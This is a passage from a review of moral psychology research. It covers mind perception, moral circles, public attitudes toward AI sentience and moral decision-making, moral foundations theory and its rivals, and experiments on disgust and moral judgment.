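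Tzelios, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception*, found only one dimension in how people perceive minds, running from no mind to a highly developed mind. In four studies, students rated at least 40 entities each, including a chair, a cyclone and the United Nations. One dimension explained 80 to 85 percent of the variance. But the students rated the entities on no more than 11 capacities, which left little room for finer distinctions, and the many mindless things on the list made the contrast between having a mind and lacking one especially prominent.

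This result is closer to Gray's than it seems, because in the 2007 data experience accounted for 88 percent of the variance and agency for only 8. The dispute is largely about whether agency's small share matters. It does for moral judgment, because a single scale can't explain why people would protect a baby more than a robot but be more willing to hold the robot responsible.

The three-part division may also be partly specific to the United States, since Tzelios and colleagues note that it holds less well in other countries. Adults and children in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu all separated thinking from bodily sensation, but they differed on whether social emotions belong with the body, with the mind or in a category of their own.

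### What widens and narrows moral concern

People also differ in how many beings they care about. In 2016 Charlie Crimston and colleagues published the Moral Expansiveness Scale, in which people place 30 entities in an inner circle of moral concern, an outer circle, the fringes, or outside the boundary. The entities include relatives, foreigners, murderers, chimpanzees, fish and trees. Each placement scores from three points (inner circle) to zero (outside), so totals range from 0 to 90.

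People with higher totals on the scale scored higher on empathy and identified more with humanity as a whole. They were also more willing to put humanitarian and environmental concerns above national self-interest and more likely to volunteer, and these links remained after the researchers accounted for related traits such as empathy. The scale therefore seems to measure something distinct from those traits. These correlations don't show what causes someone's moral circle to grow.

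Experiments have identified some influences on which beings people think deserve moral concern. Simon Laham found in 2009 that people who crossed out the beings they would exclude ended up including more than people who picked out the beings they would include. Brock Bastian and colleagues found that moral concern for animals grew when people considered how animals resemble humans, but not when they considered how humans resemble animals. Self-interest can reduce moral concern. In a small experiment by Steve Loughnan and colleagues, people who had just eaten dried beef felt less obliged to show concern for animals than people who had eaten nuts, and gave a cow a lower moral status.

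### Public views on feelings and rights in AI

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) summarizes research showing that people routinely exclude AI systems from the moral circle, though some express concern for their welfare and rights. That concern grows when researchers emphasize a system's human-likeness, helpfulness, autonomy or capacity for experience. People also tend to see systems such as ChatGPT more as moral agents than as moral patients, which fits Kismet's position in 2007.

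The share of people who think AI can feel depends on how researchers ask. Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues surveyed Americans from 2021 to 2023. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) reports that 20 percent believed existing AI systems were sentient, 38 percent supported legal rights for sentient AI and 69 percent supported a ban on developing sentient AI. Attributions of sentience rose over the period. Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming (2024) instead let people express degrees of confidence. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) reports that most of their American participants gave large language models at least some chance of having conscious experience. Someone who thinks the chance is one in ten would count toward that majority but would answer no if asked yes or no. People still attribute much less sentience to AI than to living things.

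Expectations about the future are higher. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) cites a survey of 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the American public. Their median estimates of the chance that AI will have subjective experience by 2034 were between 25 and 30 percent.

The newest poll suggests little support for AI rights. In The Center Square's *Poll* (June 2026), 77 percent of registered voters said that AI should always be treated as a tool under human control, and 11 percent said that advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood. Support for eligibility was 11 percent among both Democrats and Republicans, and 21 percent among voters aged 18 to 29.

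The two figures for rights, 38 percent and 11 percent, come from different questions, so they can't show whether support fell. Anthis's team asked about AI that is sentient, so participants could say yes and still oppose rights for existing systems. The 2026 poll didn't assume sentience, offered "tool" as the alternative and added the idea of personhood.

### Machines that make moral decisions

In 2018 Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported nine studies of whether people want machines to make moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war. People preferred human decision-makers, even when the machine's decision turned out well. Bigman and Gray attribute this aversion to the belief that machines can neither fully think nor feel. The aversion weakened when the machine only advised a human, or when the machine seemed more expert or more able to feel, but it was hard to eliminate.

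People nevertheless have firm expectations of a machine that does decide. In 2015 Malle and colleagues asked 316 people about a runaway train that would kill four miners unless a repairman, or a repair robot, diverted it toward one. Participants expected the robot to divert the train more strongly than they expected the man to, and they blamed the robot more than the man for doing nothing. Later work by Malle's group found this difference for a mechanical-looking robot but not for a humanlike one, and people in Japan also put more blame on a robot that did nothing. These results are compatible with Bigman and Gray's, because someone can think that a robot shouldn't be in charge of the switch and still think that, once it is, it should save the four.

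Self-driving cars make the choice less abstract because the person judging might be the one sacrificed. Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan surveyed 1,928 Americans in 2015. In one survey, 76 percent thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. People approved of such cars and wanted others to buy them, but they preferred a car for themselves that would protect its passengers no matter what. The median likelihood of buying a self-driving car fell from 59 to 21 on a 100-point scale if the government required it to minimize deaths. The researchers warned that such a rule could lead to more deaths by delaying the adoption of safer cars.

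Psychologists call the choice between driverless cars a social dilemma, because each buyer does better with a car that protects its passengers, but everyone would be safer if all the cars minimized deaths. Here, as in the trolley cases, people can approve of a sacrifice without being impartial. But the respondents had almost certainly never ridden in a driverless car, and they were stating intentions, not buying anything. The same team later built the Moral Machine, a website that collected judgments about such crashes from around the world.

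Most cars with automated features still share control with a person. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people to assign blame for hypothetical crashes in which a car with two drivers killed a pedestrian. Either driver could be a human or a machine, and one could override the other. If only one driver made an error, people blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. If a human and a machine both made errors, people blamed the machine less than the human.

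The machine's lack of a mind can't fully explain this, because people did blame it when it alone was at fault. They seem to blame it less when a human also erred. Awad and colleagues concluded that juries might be too lenient toward manufacturers, and that laws might regulate these cars better than court verdicts would. Beliefs about minds could alter this pattern, since *AI and Consciousness* cites evidence that people who attribute a mind to an AI are more inclined to shift responsibility onto it.

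These findings date from before most people had used a chatbot, and familiarity may have changed attitudes. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 49 percent of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33 percent in 2024. But more people expected AI to have a bad effect on them and on society than a good one, and most thought it was advancing too quickly. Wider use hasn't produced general trust, though Pew didn't ask who should make moral decisions.

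### Machines that give moral advice

People often rate moral advice from AI highly when they don't know where it came from. In 2024 Eyal Aharoni and colleagues had 299 American adults compare explanations of why certain acts were wrong, some by people and some by the language model GPT-4. Participants rated the model's answers higher on almost every quality, including trustworthiness. Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared advice from a later model, GPT-4o, with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's replies in his *New York Times* column, The Ethicist. Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

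The ratings measure how good the advice seems to lay readers, not whether its reasoning is sound, and readers may be responding partly to its style. It is also hard to hide who wrote the advice. Aharoni's participants could tell the model's answers from the human ones more often than chance, perhaps because the model's were better.

Researchers call such experiments moral Turing tests, after Alan Turing's proposal to test whether a judge can tell a machine from a person in conversation. In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) showed 153 people answers to Greene's dilemmas written by humans and by two older OpenAI models, and paid them for correctly guessing the source. Participants were right 64 percent of the time with the earlier model and 71 percent with the later one. Typos, length and first-person pronouns influenced their guesses. These results are weak evidence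 about current models, which write very differently.

In personal dilemmas such as the footbridge case, participants agreed more with the models' answers than with the human ones, though this was significant only for the later model. Yet they agreed less with answers they believed came from a machine, which Garcia and colleagues call an anti-AI bias. The study doesn't establish that the belief came first, because participants guessed the source themselves and may have attributed answers to a machine because they disliked them.

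Simon Myers and Jim Everett (2025) avoided this problem by telling participants whether an adviser was a human or an AI. In four studies with 2,604 people, participants trusted AI advisers less than human ones. They also trusted both kinds of adviser less when the advice was utilitarian, and they expected AI to be utilitarian. Even participants who agreed with an AI adviser's decision expected to disagree with the AI more often in the future than with a human adviser. The expectation that AI is utilitarian may be mistaken, because the models in Garcia's experiment were no more utilitarian than the human participants, and the later model was less so in personal dilemmas.

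People can prefer a machine's advice when they see only the text and distrust the same kind of advice when they know its source. Experiments that label the source are closer to everyday use, because people who consult a chatbot know what it is. But those experiments also include people who would never ask a machine for advice. In Pew's 2026 survey, 10 percent of American adults said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice, and they probably trust chatbots more than the average participant in the experiments does.

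## Moral foundations theory, its rivals and political disagreement

People who agree about which beings can be wronged may still disagree about what counts as wronging them, or about whether a wrong needs a victim. According to moral foundations theory, which Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed in 2004, morality rests on several separate intuitive concerns, of which avoiding harm is only one. Kurt Gray's theory of dyadic morality reduces all of these concerns to perceived harm, and Oliver Scott Curry's theory of morality as cooperation derives them from the problems of living in groups. The dispute has attracted attention outside psychology because Haidt's group used their theory to explain why liberals and conservatives disagree.

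### From fieldwork in India to a list of foundations

In the 1980s the anthropologist Richard Shweder and his colleagues asked people in an Indian temple town and in Chicago to judge the same acts. Brahmins in India thought it immoral for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death, because this violated rules about the pollution that death causes. Americans saw nothing wrong with it. Shweder later divided moral concerns into three "ethics": autonomy (harm, rights and justice), community (duty and hierarchy) and divinity (sanctity and pollution).

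In 1993, Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias told 360 adults and children in Brazil and the United States stories about offensive acts without victims, such as a woman cleaning her toilet with a flag. Students at elite universities mostly treated the acts as matters of convention or personal preference. Most other participants, especially in Brazil, judged them morally wrong, and their emotional reactions predicted their judgments better than their beliefs about harmful consequences did.

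Haidt and Joseph then looked for concerns that recur in anthropology and in evolutionary accounts of social life. They settled on five:

- care, which they trace to the need to protect children
- fairness, to the need to find reliable partners
- loyalty, to competition between groups
- authority, to life in hierarchies
- purity, also called sanctity, to the danger of parasites and contaminated food

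According to moral foundations theory, evolution gives people a rough set of moral concerns, which each culture then revises. Researchers call care and fairness the individualizing foundations because they protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity the binding foundations because they hold groups together.

In 2013 Jesse Graham, Haidt and colleagues set out five criteria for adding a moral concern to the list of foundations. People must commonly use the concern to judge others' behavior, even when that behavior doesn't affect them. Violations must provoke automatic emotional reactions. The concern must be widespread, though not necessarily universal. There must be evidence that people are innately prepared to learn it, and a good evolutionary model of it must already exist. These criteria are fairly demanding for new candidates, but they make existing foundations hard to remove.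 If a society turned out not to care about purity, for example, purity could still meet the third criterion. The theorists also left the number of foundations open, writing that there might be five or 122, but certainly more than one.

### The questionnaire and its revision

Most of the evidence comes from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which Graham and colleagues published in 2011. It has 30 items, six for each foundation. In half of them, people rate how relevant a consideration is to deciding whether something is right or wrong, such as whether some people were treated differently from others. In the other half, they agree or disagree with statements, such as that people shouldn't do disgusting things even if nobody is harmed.

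In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, Atari, Haidt and colleagues accept several criticisms of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Its fairness questions mixed the idea that everyone should get the same with the idea that people should get what they earn, though people can hold one without the other. A purity question asked whether someone had acted in a way God would approve of, so it partly measured religious belief. A fairness item stated that it is wrong for rich children to inherit a lot while poor children inherit nothing, which is close to a question about tax policy.

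The group therefore published a 36-item version in 2023 that measures six foundations instead of five. People rate how well each statement describes them, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely well).

| Foundation | Concern | Sample statement |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Avoiding physical and emotional damage to others | "Caring for people who have suffered is an important virtue." |
| Equality | Equal treatment and equal outcomes | "Our society would have fewer problems if people had the same income." |
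| Proportionality | Rewards that match merit or contribution | "I think people who are more hardworking should end up with more money." |
| Loyalty | Cooperating with one's group against others | "Everyone should defend their country, if called upon." |
| Authority | Deference to legitimate authority and tradition | "I think obedience to parents is an important virtue." |
| Purity | Avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination | "I believe chastity is an important virtue." |

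### Liberals and conservatives

In 2009 Graham, Haidt and Brian Nosek reported four studies of how the foundations relate to American politics. They asked people how relevant each concern was to their moral judgments, whether they agreed with moral statements, and how much money they would want to do things such as kick a dog. They also compared sermons from liberal and conservative churches. Liberals relied mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives spread their concern more evenly over all five foundations. Haidt and Graham had already concluded that conservatives have moral concerns that liberals don't recognize as moral. If so, a liberal who hears an argument about respect for authority may think it is a cover for prejudice.

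The basic finding has held up. *Many Labs 2* reproduced part of it, and Kivikangas, Fernández-Castilla and colleagues, in *Moral foundations and political orientation*, confirmed it in a meta-analysis of 89 samples with 33,804 participants in total. They also analyzed the answers of 192,870 visitors to YourMorals.org, the website run by Haidt's group. These visitors showed larger political differences than the independent samples, probably in part because people who seek out a morality quiz tend to be interested in politics. The differences also varied between countries, between Black and White respondents, and between social and economic conservatism.

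Castilla-Estévez, in *Moral foundations, political identity and culture outside the USA*, notes that the meta-analysis drew mainly on American samples. Atari's group has since tested the revised questionnaire in 19 countries, from Argentina to the United Arab Emirates, with about 205 people in each. People on the right scored higher than people on the left on proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity, and lower on care and equality. Equality had the strongest relationship with ideology.

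The result for equality is less informative than it looks, because the equality scale predicts political views partly by measuring them directly. Four of its six statements concern money or income, including one that the world would be better if everyone made the same amount, and disagreement about economic equality is a large part of what separates left from right. The researchers tried to avoid a political tone and succeeded with the care statements, but for equality the revision replaced one question about inheritance with several about income.

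### Problems with the measurements

If there are five foundations, a person's answers to the six loyalty questions should correlate more closely with each other than with their answers to the care questions. In many samples the original questionnaire barely met this test. Atari and colleagues report that the five-foundation model fit the data better than models with one or two groups of questions, but still fell well below the usual standards of fit. In one study of 27 countries, answers did not follow the same pattern everywhere, so differences between countries' average scores had no clear meaning. Doğruyol and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable*, using data from 30 societies. However, Atari's group points out that Doğruyol's team sorted the societies into just two groups, WEIRD and non-WEIRD, which can hide differences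 within each.

Don Davis, Kenneth Rice and colleagues found a similar problem within the United States when they compared Black and White participants, according to PsyPost. Conservatism was more weakly related to authority and purity among Black participants, and this held in a second sample of 490. Black and White people with the same level of a moral concern also seemed to answer the questions differently, which makes it risky to compare the groups' averages. Many Black Americans hold traditional religious views and vote for Democrats, so the word "conservative" may mean something different to them, which could explain the weaker relationship. The revised questionnaire hasn't resolved the issue, because its American samples were only about 9 to 13 percent Black.

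Haidt's group answered the wider criticism by developing the new version with participants from India, Iran, Ecuador, China and the United States. It performs better than the old one. Answers to the questions on each foundation are consistent with one another in all 19 countries. The new scores explained an average of 37 percent of the variance in related measures, such as authoritarianism and religiosity, compared with 30 percent for the old ones. Researchers can now compare average scores between countries for every foundation except purity, which missed the group's own standard.

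The new data also undermined the theory's division into individualizing and binding foundations. The division appeared clearly in American data, but in 16 of the 19 countries all six foundations formed a single cluster. Only Ireland, New Zealand and Peru had two clusters, and one of Peru's consisted of equality and purity. Atari and colleagues conclude that the division may be a feature of WEIRD societies.

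Purity showed the largest cultural differences. The more a country differed culturally from the United States, the higher its people scored on purity (a correlation of 0.43, compared with 0.25 for loyalty and less than 0.2 for the other foundations). Average purity scores ranged from 2.5 in Ireland to 4.2 in Egypt. Religion mattered more than country. Muslims averaged 3.9, Christians 3.2 and people with no religion 2.5.

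Some of these patterns may come from the way people answer questionnaires. Agreeing with any of the 36 statements raises a person's score, so someone who tends to agree with whatever they read will score high on all six foundations. This might help explain why the foundations formed one cluster in so many countries, and why Japan had the lowest average on five of the six. It might also explain an odd result from a later study, mostly of Americans, in which people with higher purity scores tended to have more psychopathic traits (a correlation of 0.43). The group's tests of comparability between countries would not necessarily catch this, because a habit that raises all the answers equally looks the same as stronger moral concern.

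### Whether politics shapes moral foundations

Haidt's group thinks that moral intuitions lead people toward political positions. But someone might join a political side first, perhaps because of family or friends, and then learn to value what that side values. Surveys that question people only once can't distinguish these possibilities.

A panel study, which questions the same people more than once, can better test whether moral foundations shape politics or politics shapes moral foundations. If foundations shape politics, then among people with the same political views in the first survey, those who value authority more should have moved to the right by the next. If politics shapes foundations, then among people who value authority equally in the first survey, the more conservative should value it more by the next.

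In *Ideology Justifies Morality*, Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith (2019) tracked moral foundations and political attitudes over time. According to Penn State, they used more than a thousand participants in the American National Election Studies, more than 400 Australians, and several hundred Americans from an online work platform. Political attitudes were stable over time, while scores on the foundations were less so. They found what they call "some evidence" that political attitudes predict foundations better than foundations predict political attitudes. Two of them had earlier found little genetic influence on the foundations, which is surprising if the foundations are innate dispositions.

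The finding that people's foundation scores change between surveys and predict their later politics poorly counts against the claim that foundations are the stable source of ideology. But a questionnaire that measured moral concerns badly could produce similar results even if the concerns themselves were stable and predicted politics well. Hatemi and colleagues tested for measurement problems and found no sign that they explained the results. The original questionnaire has performed poorly elsewhere, though, so a panel study with the revised version would be more convincing. A separate experiment found that political framing changes how strongly people endorse the foundations, so politics at least partly influences the answers people give.

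Blumenau and Lauderdale (2025), in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Very Similar Sets of Foundations*, question whether the difference between liberals and conservatives lies in their moral intuitions. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire asks people to describe their own moral thinking, although Haidt holds that they have little insight into it. Blumenau and Lauderdale instead used 74 short stories, each describing a violation of one foundation. They showed pairs of these to 1,598 British and 2,375 American adults and asked which act was worse. In one pair, a man lies about how many days he has taken off work, and another punishes his dog by leaving it out in the rain.

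Liberals and conservatives ranked the acts almost identically, with a correlation of 0.91 in the United States and 0.94 in Britain. Even strong liberals and strong conservatives in the United States agreed closely (0.82). When another group of Americans compared statements from the original questionnaire, the correlation was 0.37 between liberals and conservatives and 0.05 between strong liberals and strong conservatives. Conservatives judged disloyal acts somewhat more harshly than liberals did, but people across the political spectrum thought disloyalty and disrespect for authority were less serious than cruelty, cheating or degrading behavior.

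Blumenau and Lauderdale infer that the two sides may differ more in how they talk about morality than in how they judge. That goes a little too far, because the stories avoided overtly political subjects and particular social groups. People can agree that abandoning a dog is worse than lying about a day off and still disagree about policing or abortion. The experiment does show that political opponents share most of their everyday moral judgments, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they have different moral senses.

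### Dyadic morality

Gray's alternative, developed with Chelsea Schein, is the theory of dyadic morality. It holds that people judge an act by comparing it with a mental template of harm. The template is a typical wrong, in which an agent intentionally causes damage to a vulnerable patient, as when a man beats a child. The more closely an act matches the template, the more immoral it seems. The act must also break a norm and provoke a negative feeling, which is why people don't condemn a dentist for causing pain. The agent and the patient correspond to agency and experience, the two dimensions of mind perception.

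The theory of dyadic morality explains moral judgment in terms of perceived harm. Someone who believes that blasphemy damages the soul perceives a harm, whether or not souls exist. On this view, violations of purity and loyalty are harms that some people see and others don't, so explaining these judgments doesn't require a separate mental system.

In 2014 Gray, Schein and Adrian Ward reported five studies suggesting that people see victims even in acts that seem wrong but harmless, like the incest in Haidt's story of Julie and Mark. Participants were more likely to say that such acts had a victim when they had to answer quickly. Thinking about the acts also brought ideas of harm to mind and made other people's suffering seem greater. If people invented victims only to justify their judgments, they should have reported fewer when they had less time. Royzman's finding that students didn't believe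 the incest story was harmless also suggests that people see harm in such acts.

Purity remains the hardest case because people seem to judge it by different rules. The agent's intention seems to matter less, as it did for the food taboo in the ten-society study. Joshua Rottman and Liane Young found that the amount also matters less. People judge a harmful act considerably worse when it does more damage, but they can judge a trace of contamination almost as bad as a lot of it. A replication with 783 participants at 12 sites in five African countries was consistent with the original American result.

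Gray and Jonathan Keeney replied that researchers had chosen poor examples. The standard purity stories involve acts such as sex with a dead chicken, which are much stranger and often less serious than the harms they are compared with, so oddness or mildness might explain the differences. Graham disputed that this explains them away. The complaint about the examples is fair, but purity violations don't have to be bizarre or trivial. Those in Blumenau and Lauderdale's experiment could happen in everyday life, and people judged them about as wrong as cruelty and cheating. The experiment can't show whether people saw harm in them, because the researchers didn't ask.

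Gray's group has since applied the theory to politics. In *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims*, Womick, Kubin and colleagues argue from twelve studies that liberals and conservatives share a concern with harm but differ in whom they assume to be especially vulnerable to it. The researchers sort possible victims into four clusters: the environment, the "othered" (such as immigrants), the powerful (such as police officers) and the divine (such as the Bible). Liberals see more vulnerability in the first two and conservatives in the last two. Liberals also draw a sharper line between vulnerable and invulnerable groups, while conservatives tend to see people as similarly vulnerable. These assumptions predicted moral judgments, implicit attitudes and charitable behavior, and they usually explained the link between ideology and moral judgment better than the foundations did.

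This account explains disputes over a single issue better than the foundations do. Both sides of an argument over policing talk about harm, one to suspects and the other to officers, and a difference in how much they value care wouldn't explain that. But the measure of vulnerability has the same weakness as the equality questions. Asking how vulnerable police officers are is close to asking about politics, and people may decide a group is vulnerable after they have taken its side.

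Haidt's group raises a more basic objection, that "harm" can be defined broadly enough to cover anything. They titled one reply "A straw man can never beat a shapeshifter." If someone condemns a private act without mentioning a victim, a defender of the theory can say that the person perceived harm to the soul, to society or to whoever did the act, so no moral judgment could count against the theory.

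Gray can answer that researchers measure perceived harm by asking people, so the theory could in principle be refuted if people consistently condemned acts that they rated harmless. In practice the ratings are hard to interpret, because Gray also holds that seeing an act as wrong makes people see a victim. Harm and wrongness would then be correlated even if a sense of impurity had produced the verdict. Experiments that change how harmful an act seems are better evidence. In Stanley's experiments, reading about possible harms made people's verdicts only slightly harsher. This suggests that perceived harm affects verdicts, but researchers have not shown that it explains anywhere near all condemnation.

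### Morality as cooperation

Curry starts from game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each person's best choice depends on what others do. He argues that morality is a set of solutions to recurring problems of cooperation, and that the mathematics tells us how many kinds there are. His list has seven:

- helping family, because relatives share genes
- loyalty to one's group, because people achieve more by coordinating
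- reciprocity, because trading favors pays only if people return them
- bravery, which lets people win contests by displaying strength instead of fighting
- respect for superiors, which lets the weaker side end a contest safely
- fairness in dividing disputed resources
- respect for property, which settles disputes in favor of whoever had the thing first

Moral foundations theory puts family and group together under loyalty and has no foundation for bravery or property. Curry's list leaves out purity, which Atari and colleagues consider a serious omission because purity matters so much outside WEIRD societies. Curry's method has the advantage that he must identify a distinct problem of cooperation before adding a type of morality, and can't add one just because people care about something.

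In 2019 Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse tested the theory on ethnographies, the accounts anthropologists write after living in a society. They searched ethnographies of 60 societies around the world for passages that described one of the seven kinds of behavior and showed whether people there thought it good or bad. Of 962 such judgments, 961 were positive. The exception came from Chuuk, a group of islands in Micronesia, where stealing openly could be admirable because it showed that the thief wasn't afraid of others. Even that fits another of the seven types, as a display of dominance.

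The survey is good evidence that people nearly everywhere approve of the seven types of cooperative behavior. It is weaker evidence that morality consists of cooperation, because the researchers searched only for those seven types and would not have counted a rule about food, sex or burial that had nothing to do with cooperation. The rule in Shweder's example, against a son cutting his hair after his father's death, would have counted only if an ethnographer had described it as, say, respect for a parent. The survey also didn't measure how people rank the seven when they conflict, which is where moral disagreement usually arises.

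### Three explanations of burning a flag

Suppose a man burns his country's flag at a protest, and many of his fellow citizens think it was immoral. The physical act can't fully explain their judgment, since the United States Flag Code recommends burning flags that are too worn to display, in a dignified way. Each theory has to explain what the protest burning means to the people who condemn it.

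In moral foundations theory, the obvious reason people condemn a man for burning a flag is disloyalty. But Haidt (2016), on the website for his book The Righteous Mind, also lists flag burning among the issues that disgust underlies. Some people may consider the flag sacred, so burning it is more like desecrating a church than betraying a team. In dyadic morality, people condemn the man because they see a victim, such as soldiers' families, the nation or even the flag. PsyPost reports that in preliminary studies by Womick's group, people who saw entities such as the American flag as highly vulnerable also gave them higher moral status. In Curry's theory, the man is signaling that his group can no longer count on him.

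Showing that patriots object more than others wouldn't distinguish between the three theories, because all of them predict it. Telling participants that the country is under attack wouldn't help much either. A threat makes the nation seem more vulnerable, which should increase condemnation according to Gray's theory, but it also makes loyalty more valuable, which should increase condemnation according to the other two.

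A better experiment would separate suffering from group membership. Participants could read about someone burning the flag of a country that no longer exists in front of an old woman who was born there and still loves it. She suffers, but there is no group left to betray. Gray's theory predicts that people will condemn the act strongly. Curry's predicts that they will object mainly to the disrespect for an elderly person, and so judge burning her favorite photograph to be about as bad. In a second version, a citizen would burn his own country's flag alone and nobody would ever find out. If people rate this as harmless but still wrong, that would be a serious problem for dyadic morality, as long as the researchers have checked that participants believe the story.

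Testing purity would need another comparison, between scorching a corner of the flag and burning all of it. If people judge the two almost equally wrong, and their purity scores predict this better than their loyalty scores do, they are judging flag burning more as contamination than as betrayal. That would support Haidt's decision to treat purity as a separate foundation and would be hard for Curry to explain. Gray could still account for the result if people also thought that scorching a corner harmed the flag, or the nation, nearly as much as burning all of it.

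## Disgust, order and wording as influences on moral judgment

In Haidt's model, people condemn incest because they feel a flash of revulsion at it. Researchers can test whether disgust can produce or strengthen a verdict by making people feel it for a reason unrelated to the case they are judging. Psychologists call such unrelated feelings incidental affect. If a foul smell in the room makes people condemn a bribe-taking politician more harshly, the feeling must have contributed, since the smell is no evidence about the politician. Such an effect would also worry philosophers, because it would mean that some verdicts depend on things everyone agrees are morally irrelevant. The order in which people read cases and the words used to describe them raise the same worry.

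### Experiments that induce disgust

Thalia Wheatley and Haidt published the first experiment of this kind in 2005. They hypnotized people to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read a particular word, either "take" or "often". Participants then read stories about moral offenses and rated the same behavior as more immoral when the story contained their word.

In 2008 Simone Schnall, Haidt and two colleagues found that people exposed to a foul-smelling spray judged offenses more harshly. Three other methods had this effect only on people who said they paid close attention to their bodily states: sitting at a dirty desk, writing about a disgusting experience, and watching a scene from the film *Trainspotting* in which an addict searches a filthy toilet for his drugs.

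Schnall, Benton and Harvey (2008), in *With a clean conscience*, reported that cleanliness has the opposite effect. In one experiment, people unscrambled sentences containing either cleanliness-related or neutral words. In the other, everyone watched the toilet scene and half then washed their hands. Both the cleanliness words and hand-washing seemed to make judgments milder. In 2011 Kendall Eskine, Natalie Kacinik and Jesse Prinz gave 57 people a bitter herbal drink, fruit punch or water while they judged six stories, including one about a man who cooks and eats his dead dog. Those who had the bitter drink judged the characters much more harshly.

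All of these experiments were small, and two teams repeated some of them with far more people. *Does Cleanliness Influence Moral Judgments?* (Johnson, Cheung and Donnellan, 2014) used Schnall's materials and enough participants to have a 99 percent chance of detecting effects of the original size. *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment* (Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues) combined 11 repetitions of the drink experiment, run in the United States and Europe. In the table, a negative d means milder judgments. The replication figures for the drinks are calculated from the test statistics that Ghelfi's team reported.

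| Experiment | Original d (people) | Replication d (people) |
|---|---|---|
| Words about cleanliness | −0.60 (40) | −0.01 (208) |
| Washing hands after the film | −0.85 (43) | 0.01 (126) |
| Bitter drink compared with water | 1.09 (54 in all groups) | about 0.10 (1,137 in all groups) |
| Bitter drink compared with fruit punch | 1.22 (same 54) | about −0.05 (same 1,137) |

People in the replication did find the bitter drink disgusting, rating it 5.8 out of 7 on average. In one analysis, judgments were slightly harsher after the bitter drink than after water, but not harsher than after the punch. If disgust had caused the difference, people who had the pleasant punch should have judged less harshly than those who had the bitter drink. People who had the bitter drink were also more likely than those who had water to guess at least part of the hypothesis, which could explain a small difference.

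In *Clean Data*, Schnall objected to the cleanliness replications. In the first one, 38 percent of the control group's answers were the most severe rating possible, compared with 28 percent in her own experiment. She argued that this was a ceiling effect, meaning that too many answers were at the top of the scale for it to register differences. Yarkoni disputed this in *There is no ceiling effect in Johnson, Cheung, & Donnellan (2014)* (2014). Schnall's objection is weak because she had predicted that cleanliness would make judgments milder, and people at the top of a scale can still move down. Some may have held views so severe that a slightly milder opinion would still get the top rating, but more than 60 percent of the answers were below the top. A ceiling could have shrunk the original effect but is unlikely to have erased it.

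Schnall also cited two smaller replications that had found effects of 0.47 and 0.48. FORRT's *With a Clean Conscience*, a page in an online record of replications, lists three successes, three failures and one mixed result. One of the successes, a study of 60 people, has a confidence interval that includes zero. Another, Huang's *Does cleanliness influence moral judgments?* (2014), found the effect only when participants put little effort into their answers. FORRT lists two later attempts to repeat Huang's result, and both failed.

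### The meta-analysis and the reply

Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, combined 50 experiments, 19 of them unpublished. The average effect of incidental disgust was d = 0.11, or about 0.3 percent of the variation in people's judgments. The published studies averaged 0.17 and the unpublished ones 0.03. Smaller published studies tended to report larger effects, which is a sign of publication bias. A standard method that estimates how many studies are missing and fills them in added ten, and the corrected effect was −0.01.

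Corrections of this kind are rough because nobody knows what the missing studies found. But even the uncorrected effect is too small for most of the experiments to have detected. If the true d is 0.11, a study needs about 1,300 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of a significant result.

Landy and Goodwin consider 0.11 an upper limit on the effect, because many of the methods may provoke disapproval as well as disgust. Viewers may disapprove of the addict in the film, and people made to work at a greasy desk may be annoyed with the experimenter. Either reaction might lead them to judge the next offender more harshly, even if disgust had no effect.

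In *Landy and Goodwin (2015) Confirmed Most of Our Findings*, Schnall, Haidt and colleagues rejected these conclusions, which Landy and Goodwin defended as tentative but appropriate. Schnall's side had two main reasons to expect that disgust affects moral judgment. First, the meta-analysis found the largest effects for tastes and smells, but the bitter drink later had no effect in more than a thousand people. Second, disgust might affect only certain people, such as those who attend closely to their bodies. Johnson, Wortman and colleagues tested this with 1,412 people in *The Effects of Disgust on Moral Judgments*. They found no overall effect of disgust, and neither attention to bodily states nor how readily people could tell what mood they were in made a difference.

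Emotion may still play a part in moral judgment despite the evidence against incidental disgust. Disgust at the act itself could matter even if disgust at a smell doesn't, because people may be good at telling the two apart. Edward Royzman, Goodwin and Robert Leeman tested this possibility in 2011 with dilemmas in which someone could prevent serious harm only by committing incest. People's views about which option would cause less harm predicted their verdicts better than the strength of their disgust and sympathy did. It is also unclear how often wrongdoing causes physical disgust. *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality* (2025) describes an unresolved debate over whether "moral disgust" is partly a way of speaking.

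### People who are easily disgusted

People who are more easily disgusted tend to be harsher moral judges. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2022), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, found an average correlation of 0.23 across data from 72,443 people, so disgust sensitivity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in moral judgment. Researchers have sometimes treated this correlation as support for the experiments on induced disgust, but *Four Unwarranted Assumptions about the Role of Emotion in Moral Judgment*, in Emotion Researcher, points out that there is very little evidence that a lasting disposition and a passing feeling have comparable effects.

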